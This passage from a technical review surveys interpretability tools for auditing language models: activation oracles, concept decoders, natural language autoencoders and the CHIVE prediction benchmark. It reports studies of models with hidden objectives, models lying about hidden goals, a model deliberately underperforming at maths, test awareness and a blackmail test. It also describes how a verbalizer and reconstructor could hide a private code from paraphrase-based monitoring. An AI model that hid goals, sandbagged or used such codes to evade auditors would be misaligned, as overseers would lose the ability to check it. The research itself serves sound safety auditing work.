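Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested oracles without this advantage. They took two of the small models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one that prefers Italian food and one that brings up submarines, and trained an oracle on each. The Italian-food oracle detected the submarine habit about as well as an oracle trained on a clean model did, but it was consistently worse at detecting the preference for Italian food. The submarine oracle was worse at detecting the submarine habit. The result held for every method the researchers used to implant the quirk in the target, and for both raw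 activations and activation differences.

Their tentative explanation starts by splitting an activation into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the model's average activation and δ(x) is the part that depends on the text x. The training questions are all about x, so the oracle learns to ignore μ, which never helps it answer. It also learns to ignore a quirk that is present throughout the training activations, because no correct answer ever mentions it. An oracle trained on a clean model does not learn to ignore the quirk.

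Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the same effect with secret words and traced it inside the oracle. Their targets were versions of Qwen3-8B that gave hints about a word such as "leaf" or "moon". In the clearest set of results, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a target with a different secret word were right 71% of the time, and those trained on a target with the same word were right 35% of the time. Every oracle did poorly on targets that refused to talk about their word, and the differences between oracles were smaller there.

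The information had reached the oracle, but the adapter kept it out of the answer. A probe could identify the word from the oracle's own activations, and when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23, the oracle gave the word a higher probability again.

Both studies are worst cases, with small models that fully expressed the behaviour before anyone trained an oracle on them. But developers could face the same problem, because training one oracle on a base model and reusing it on every fine-tuned version saves money. A flaw in the base model could then escape every audit. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend testing oracles on the model they were built from. It is unclear whether an oracle trained on an early checkpoint, before the flaw appeared, would work on the finished model.

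### Better training questions

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the vagueness and invention. The team included Karvonen, who led the original work, and Nanda, who co-wrote the critique. They suspected that many of the original questions were about prompt details that the activations didn't contain, which would teach an oracle to guess or be vague.

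To write better questions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also replaced web text with the target's own reasoning in the text-prediction task, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which they added the activations.

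They measured the effects with AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes several of Jakkli and colleagues' tasks. One test gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. After adjustment for chance, the original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing only the conversational questions raised this to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for avoiding invention rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain, but remained low.

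Bauer and colleagues also argue that the original oracles were better than they had seemed. Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy, in which a target changes its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it tended to give "yes" a relatively higher score when the target was being sycophantic. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, was 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUC of only 0.60 on their version of the task, but they used 20 prompts, which is too few to be conclusive.

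The original oracle also explained backtracking better when it had more input. Its explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it read activations from only the last token before a target backtracked, and 2.10 when it read activations from the last 50 tokens. The higher score was slightly better than that of an ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text.

These results make oracles more usable, but they don't establish that auditors need them. On narrow tasks, Bauer and colleagues could train an oracle to match a simple probe, but not to clearly beat it. They also mention an early trial in which a model trained on the preceding text did about as well as one trained on activations, though they don't consider the trial reliable enough to be strong evidence. Oracles look most useful for open-ended questions, for which nobody has a probe, and for target models that do much of their reasoning without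 writing it down.

### Answers that pass through sixteen concepts

Another approach restricts what the reader receives, so that an auditor can trace its answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, 2025) splits the reader into two parts. For each token, an encoder reduces the activation of Llama 3.1 8B to the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder then answers questions using only those concepts and their strengths. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

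The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder took activations from 16 tokens, and the decoder predicted the next 16. They labelled the concepts automatically, much as others label SAE features, and then trained the decoder further on questions about what Llama assumed about its users.

On new questions of that kind, the restricted reader did about as well as a LatentQA reader with the full activations. The researchers also tested whether the restricted reader's answers revealed what Llama was about to do in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. On prompts that disguised the request as a dream, the reader succeeded 50% of the time, and no other method reached 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, the 16 concepts left out too much information. Giving the same decoder the full activations more than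 tripled its success rate, although it had never been trained on them.

With the restriction removed, the decoder also beat the LatentQA reader, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same data. Training with the restriction therefore seems to produce a better reader even if an auditor later removes the restriction, but the auditor can then no longer trace an answer to a few concepts.

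That ability is useful when an answer is surprising. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually said it was protecting the user, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as corroboration, but it is fairly weak because the same label also covers full stops, formal contexts and references to future events. A count of how often the concept is active on harmless requests would make that result easier to interpret.

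The evidence was stronger in a case where Llama answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder sometimes answered that Llama was thinking of dates, and concepts related to dates were active more than 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake, which is causal evidence that doesn't depend on the decoder.

The labels can still be obscure. When Llama had been told that a user was male, the relevant concepts included one labelled as the name "Luis" and another as "Jeff" in names of people and places. An agent that traces an answer back to these concepts has to infer that they stand for maleness. The agent might do better to ask both the restricted and the unrestricted reader, and investigate when they disagree.

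### When an agent can't check the answer

All these tests had an answer key, which a real audit lacks. An auditor could instead ask the oracle how confident it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares this method with four others on secret-word targets, using 6,000 samples for each method on each of four oracles. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

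| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUC for telling right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 41.4% | 0.582 | 0.516 |
| Its scores for five labels, from "very low" to "very high" | 41.4% | 0.425 | 0.812 |
| The probability it gave to its answer | 41.4% | 0.255 | 0.840 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40.2% | 0.057 | 0.829 |
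| Its scores for a list of 20 candidate words | 64.6% | 0.078 | 0.940 |

The written number was useless for all four oracles, and for one it averaged higher on wrong answers. Scoring a list of candidates worked best. In free text, the oracles often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password". When the free-text answer was wrong, the right word still scored highest among the candidates in a third to a half of cases.

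Most people would probably prefer an answer in a sentence, but an agent is better served by the oracle's scores for candidate answers. The scores contain more information, and an agent can easily list candidates and score them all. Researchers have begun to use oracles this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 study of whether a target recognises tests, has the oracle choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", puts the options in both orders, and averages the difference in scores.

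However, an oracle's scores are more reliable on some models than others. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes an oracle that scored whether eight models were lying when they denied having a hidden goal. With the threshold set to give a 2% false alarm rate on each model, the oracle caught between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven of them. It caught 18 of 282 lies from the eighth, which deliberately did badly at maths. An agent auditing an unfamiliar model can't know in advance how well the oracle will work, so it shouldn't clear the model on the basis of a low score.

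An agent looking for an unknown objective may also be unable to list candidate objectives. In that case, it can sample several answers and keep those that recur. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least 80% of the answers agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items, so it discarded about six in ten of the correct answers. Torrielli and colleagues suggest using confidence to decide which answers to check first.

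An oracle that draws on its own knowledge or on nearby text may give the same wrong answer every time, so repeated agreement doesn't show that an answer is true. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles with a blind spot were often confident in the wrong word. An agent should therefore vary the activations as well as resample the answer. It can repeat the question with no activations, with activations from the original model, and with activations from the same words in another conversation. If the answer never changes, it probably isn't about the target's current state. A person would find this tedious, but an agent could do it routinely if its tool allowed it. The AuditBench agent couldn't, because its oracle tool always sent the same question about the same prompts.

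An answer that passes these checks is still only a lead. If it describes a habit of the target, the agent can test it by questioning the target, but there may be no such test for a claim about what the target intended in one past conversation. If there is none, the agent should report the claim as unconfirmed and include how often the oracle repeated it and what the oracle answered when given no activations.

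## Natural language autoencoders: text written for a machine to decode

An activation oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English without being asked a question. It is trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. People and auditing agents later read the same descriptions, but the NLA isn't trained to make them useful to either.

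### The round trip

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation h in place of one token. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a reconstruction, ĥ.

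Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and train the two models to reduce the same error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

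The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the explanation as input and the true activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because the error can't pass back through a choice of words. In the open-model versions, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at random points and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words. One passage on Korean history broke off at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary said the dynasty's name needed completing. The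 verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude never had access to the activations, so the summaries are guesses based on the text.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combine it with the reward as follows:

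verbalizer's objective = −log ‖h − ĥ‖ − β · KL(verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

The KL divergence measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved since the warm start, and β sets how heavily that change is penalised. Šekrst and Geld (2026) emphasise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the fluent English comes from the warm start and this penalty, not from the goal of reconstruction.

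### Finding leads and editing them

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over one such conversation, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any real hint of it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. To discover this with an oracle, an auditor would have had to think to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

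The reconstructor also lets an auditor go from text to activations. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and about half of the completions switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". An agent could run this kind of experiment by editing a sentence, which is much easier than designing contrasting prompts.

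Adding "mouse" to an activation might just make the model write "mouse", so the researchers tried a subtler edit. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They then edited the explanation to describe a penalty for even numbers. Steering with the difference between the two versions produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of the task instructions would respond to the steering in the same way. An agent that runs such an experiment can report that the edited content influences the model's behaviour, but it would need further evidence to report that the model believes that content.

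### Looking for a private code

Two models trained together could develop a code that outsiders can't read. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and measured how much the FVE fell. Three edits that preserve meaning (paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French) each caused only a small drop, which didn't grow over training. Cutting contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences caused larger drops, but these edits also remove information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also reports no sign of a code in a released NLA. Rewording an explanation with an uninvolved model did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with the explanation of a different activation.

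These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss one made of false statements. Suppose the pair uses "the door is blue" to mean that the door is open. A careful paraphrase or a French translation would preserve the claim that the door is blue, so the reconstructor can still decode it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this kind in a synthetic setting where the true content of every activation was known. They appeared in all five runs of standard training. To expose them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained alongside the verbalizer. In the affected positions, 53% to 89% of the statements influenced the reconstruction with the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% with the independent one, while true statements kept their influence. These were toy models, and nobody has found such a code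 in a released NLA. Still, replacing the reconstructor is a stricter test than paraphrasing, and an auditing team could run it once for each NLA it uses.

### How often the explanations are wrong

Even without a code, much of the text is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations into claims and check them against the passage the model had been reading. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were loosely related to the passage. But for the rabbit couplet, the NLA quoted a line about wearing a white jacket while painting, which was nowhere in the prompt.

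The researchers found two clues to whether a claim is true. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier tokens. Themes persist across more tokens than details do, so this may partly select for vaguer claims. They also deleted claims one at a time and reconstructed the activation from the remaining text. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but results for individual passages were so noisy that the reconstructor is at best a weak check.

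The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training in Anthropic's NLAs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as FVE rose. They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the NLA, the passage contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. The true error rate may be lower, because a correct description of what the target predicted would come next might also lack support in the passage. Yet a language model given only the explanation picked the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore be very informative as a whole even if an auditor would be unwise to quote any single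 sentence from it.

### An NLA that learned from false summaries

An independent replication on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much an NLA's accuracy depends on the warm start. The researchers used Anthropic's released code and trained a control NLA normally. For a second NLA's warm start, they told Claude to write summaries that were related to the passage but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

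| Summaries used in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning removed nearly all the difference in reconstruction but left the second NLA almost entirely wrong about the text. It also made the normal NLA less accurate than it was after the warm start.

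Training did remove some nonsense. In another run, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer stopped writing this within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help tell them apart, and it takes up space in an explanation limited to 150 tokens. Training doesn't select against false statements that vary with the passage, because they can help distinguish activations.

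Even in the false summaries, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly while inventing the rest. According to the blog post *some observations about nla explanations*, removing the paragraph about the final token harms reconstruction far more than removing the two paragraphs before it. The Qwen researchers trained another NLA on last paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

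An NLA can get a respectable score from nearby words alone, without describing anything. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original passage. Its FVE was 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for a full NLA.

The replication used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration, so the exact rates may not apply to larger NLAs. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were far more accurate, but its FVE was only about 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA. Scale may well improve accuracy, but an auditor couldn't detect the improvement from the FVE.

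### Why a false account can reconstruct well

If a verbalizer described every passage about rugby as being about cricket, and vice versa, the reconstructor would learn the swap, and the loss would be the same as if the verbalizer had named the sports correctly. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, which a text can do without describing the activation correctly.

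False details can also survive because they have little effect on the reconstruction. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA, replaced them one at a time with false alternatives, and detected an effect on the reconstruction in only about 2% of cases. That is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, masking the content words ruined the reconstruction and paraphrasing did not, which suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the text's general meaning.

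Denamganaï used the reconstructor as the judge, which should favour the NLA, since the two trained together and a human reader never has the true activation to compare against. The right explanation beat explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a fluent alternative that differed by one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 test cases, that is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. All the false claims were about the content of the conversation, which an agent could check by reading it. The experiment did not directly test claims about the target's reasoning, which an agent cannot check that way.

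The loss can also fail to reward a true claim. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that points north, south, east or west with equal probability. An explanation that narrows this down to east or west is true and halves the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before, and the expected squared error stays at 2. In general, when the reconstruction also has length 1, the lowest achievable error depends only on μ(z), the average of all the activations that an explanation z could describe:

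lowest expected error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which it denoises using the explanation. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the explanation "east or west" is enough to identify east, so the verbalizer gets credit for it. On Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8% without making the explanations noticeably less useful.

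One could instead reward the verbalizer for accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 reward claims it could verify and penalise those it could show to be false. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer's descriptions became vague and hedged. For example, it described a passage about a university's Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only in the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little loss of detail. But the judge can check only claims about the input text and how it might continue. It neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor most needs an NLA for.

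### The hidden-objective game without the training data

Despite these errors, NLAs helped an agent in the game Marks and colleagues devised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools and asked it to explain the odd behaviour of the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits errors in reward models. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that contained none of the invented documents.

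In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's explanations of the answer. Some explanations, mostly at the token that marks the assistant's turn, attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, they found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools such as the SAE.

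NLAs also raised the success rate when the agent could search all of the training data. When it could search only the pretraining data, it usually tried a query such as "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. In that setting, the NLA did not help and, if anything, distracted the agent. NLAs also did not help the agent find significantly more of the target's quirks. They mainly helped it connect a quirk it had already found to the cause.

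This is better evidence for a white-box tool than most of the AuditBench results, because the NLA and the SAE were applied to the same layer of the same model and the agent had the same task. A feature label for chocolate in recipes is accurate, but the agent still has to guess what connects chocolate with doctors. An NLA can produce phrases that aren't in a predefined dictionary of features, and in this case its text stated the connection.

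However, the tools differed in more than format. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents the target was trained on, whereas the SAE learned only from activations on generic text. The verbalizer may have detected a cue in the activation and filled in the rest from its weights. That still helps an auditor, since the information came from the target, but the agent's success may owe more to the copied weights than to prose being easier to use than labels. An NLA built from the original Haiku would help separate these two effects.

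The researchers also knew which layer to use, because an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model biases just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in their main evaluations, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know about the earlier study could easily have chosen the later layer and missed the objective. Bazzani and Mossing offer a partial remedy, a verbalizer that receives activations from 28 layers at once. It did about as well as the single-layer version or better on their tests, but they did not try it on this game.

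Even with the right layer, at most 15% of runs succeeded. This is close to the 13% success rate of single runs by Bricken and colleagues' agent with the training data available, but the agent, scaffold and grader were all different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### When another model reads the explanation

NLA text often goes to a language model instead of a person. Whether it helps that model depends on what the model could already infer from the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the text or NLA explanations of a few of its own activations on that text. Qwen3-8B did better with the explanations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question. The information was in its activations, but it couldn't report it when asked directly. When both models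 had only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B, which left less for an NLA to add. A strong agent auditing a weak model may therefore learn little from an NLA that it couldn't infer for itself.

For a narrow yes-or-no question, a probe on raw activations can do better than a classifier that reads an NLA's explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* (Sood) tested two released NLAs by asking a target model questions with and without pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. On survey questions, a simple classifier using words in the explanations could identify the target's answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. It was barely better than chance at telling whether the pressure had changed that answer, with AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.60. Probes trained on the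 same activations had AUCs 0.06 to 0.28 higher. On one dataset, a probe that used a single dimension scored 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the text classifier.

This result shows that the activation contained information that the text had lost. It doesn't show that the probe is a better tool for open-ended audits, because the probe was trained on that exact question. Sood also added a sentence to the explanations, correctly stating whether the pressure had worked. The reconstructor reproduced the activation no more accurately with this sentence than with one stating the opposite, so training probably hadn't rewarded the verbalizer for including that information.

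Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they marked a wrong answer as correct in a quiz and used an NLA to judge whether this had misled the target. The score stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They suspect that activations contain little about what a model would have done otherwise. That would also fit the finding in *Would this change your answer?* that NLAs did not help predict the effects of edits to a prompt. Sood's probes suggest that activations do sometimes contain this information.

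A language model that reads the explanations can make its own errors. Sood planted a word in the explanation of every case where pressure had changed the answer, and in none of the others. Detecting that word would have been enough for a perfect score, but the language model used as a judge missed it. The explanations may therefore contain evidence even when such a judge reports none. An agent that can write code should count words across hundreds of explanations as well as read some of them.

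### Five million tokens for one transcript

Each activation's explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. The agent would then have to search or summarise text 500 times as long as the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, and many transcripts in real audits are longer.

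To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated about 25,000 tokens of explanations, and had a language model search these for signs of awareness. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But if the relevant passage makes up 2% of a transcript, 50 random tokens miss it 36% of the time. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. Sampling doesn't fully explain the shortfall, since explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either.

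Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. With 64-token windows, the 10,000-token transcript needs 157 explanations, or around 78,000 tokens if each explanation stays the same length. How much information this loses depends on how widely it is spread across tokens. When Qwen3-8B made up a licence record or a citation, signs of invention ran through the whole made-up passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window became wider than the passage. A secret word that was mostly detectable at one token became harder to find each time the window widened. An agent could start with wide windows and then examine the suspicious ones token by token.

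Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Auditors may be able to use the same trained NLA on several related models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also gave the NLAs the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. For most of the models trained to hide a secret word, the explanations revealed it.

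### A general model for reading and writing activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose extending NLAs into general activation language models. The reading half would still write descriptions from which activations can be reconstructed, but it would also learn to answer questions about activations, infer facts about users and predict the results of experiments on the model's internals. The writing half would turn a description such as "the model suspects a test" into a steering vector or a probe.

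In an early experiment with mixed results, researchers fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions, as an activation oracle does. These did better than a model with no such preparation, but training a model to reproduce the tokens before an activation, which is simpler and takes less compute, often worked about as well. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. The answers also contained confident fabrications, which the researchers found harder to recognise than an NLA's because the model could build them from material in the question.

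The writing half may be more useful to an auditing agent. An agent that receives a paragraph of prose has to decide how much of it to believe. If it received a probe instead, it could run the probe on conversations where it already knows the answer and measure the probe's error rate.

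## CHIVE: do the tools help an agent predict ordinary behaviour?

Auditing games test tools on implanted behaviour, but developers more often need to explain behaviour that nobody intended, such as a mistake a model keeps making on one prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tests activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs on unintended behaviour. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

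### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Researchers seldom know the true cause of a model's behaviour, so they can't check an explanation against it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed checking whether the explanation lets a reader predict what the model will do on related inputs, which they called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. A reader will expect the same answer about penguins. If the model answers differently, the explanation has misled the reader, even if it sounded sensible. The main measure is precision:

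precision = predictions that match the model's answer / all predictions the explanation allows

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, and it had no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations.

Chen and colleagues had human readers in mind. They note that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of what it does, but fail this test because people can't work out an answer from them. A machine might get more from such material, so the test is useful for comparing formats for different readers. *Would this change your answer?* replaces the human reader with an agent and measures how much each tool helps.

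### From an odd answer to a testable claim

The questions come from an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It first samples 30 responses from the target to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a response shows it. Next, an agent investigates by editing the prompt, typically 10 to 15 times, collecting 30 new responses after each edit and measuring the change in how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards the weaker investigations.

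One prompt contained an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses (87%), usually as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it occurred about 57% of the time. The error rate was 93% with the rest of the script removed, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause.

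The researchers turn these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers leave out cases in between. With 30 responses with the edit and 30 without, chance alone seldom produces a difference of more than about 25 points, so the true claims are reliable. For example, renaming the parameters gives a true claim, and removing the rest of the script gives a false one. The false claims are plausible because the investigating agent considered each one worth testing.

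The researchers score predictions only against the measured outcomes. The agent's written explanations are often persuasive, but the researchers expect many to be partly wrong. They also removed claims if the mechanism was vague, the edit changed several things at once or the result didn't recur, which left 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma.

### Three tools against the transcript

The predictor, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, receives the transcript, a description of the behaviour and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition it gets nothing else. In the other conditions it can call one tool up to five times. With the oracle, it chooses a passage and writes a question about it. With the NLA, it chooses up to 32 token positions per call and gets an explanation of the activation at each. With the SAE, it gets the labels of the 15 strongest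 features at each of up to 32 positions. The agent can therefore choose its own questions and positions, which the agent in AuditBench could not do.

The table gives each agent's AUROC (another name for the AUC) on the Gemma claims.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
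| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone for any of the three agents. Accuracy leads to the same conclusion. With only the transcript, Opus correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the NLA, it correctly judged 63% of the true claims and 81% of the false ones, so its overall accuracy fell from about 73% to between 71% and 72%.

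The researchers tried several ways to make the tools help, and none worked. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64, and the AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, never by a statistically significant amount. For short transcripts, they gave the agent the NLA's explanation of every token at once. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target, with the unfiltered claims, or when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before it answered. In that last case the baseline was higher, at 0.87, but the tools didn't help even on the claims where the transcript had left the agent unsure.

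Gemini did much worse with two of the tools, although it had the same claims and interface as the other agents. The NLA's explanations barely affected Opus and GPT-5.5 but cut Gemini's AUROC by 0.139. "Machine reader" is evidently too broad a category to design for, so a team that tunes a tool for one agent should test it again before giving it to another.

### Why the readings didn't help

The number of labels the SAE tool returns may be part of the explanation. One call on 32 positions returns 480 labels (15 per position), and five calls return 2,400, mostly about things the agent can already see in the transcript. But halving the number of positions made no real difference, so volume can't be the whole explanation.

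A bigger problem was that the outputs rarely stated the connection between the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, though they nearly always described both. The researchers had a language model check 479 true claims against the NLA's explanations, and it found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of them (0.6%). Searching the explanations of every token, not just those the agent had selected, raised this to 1.2%.

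Weaker hints were more common. The explanations contained some support for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. The hints alone had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims, and adding the hints to the transcript raised the AUROC by 0.001. So the NLA had picked up some information, but almost all of it was in the transcript too.

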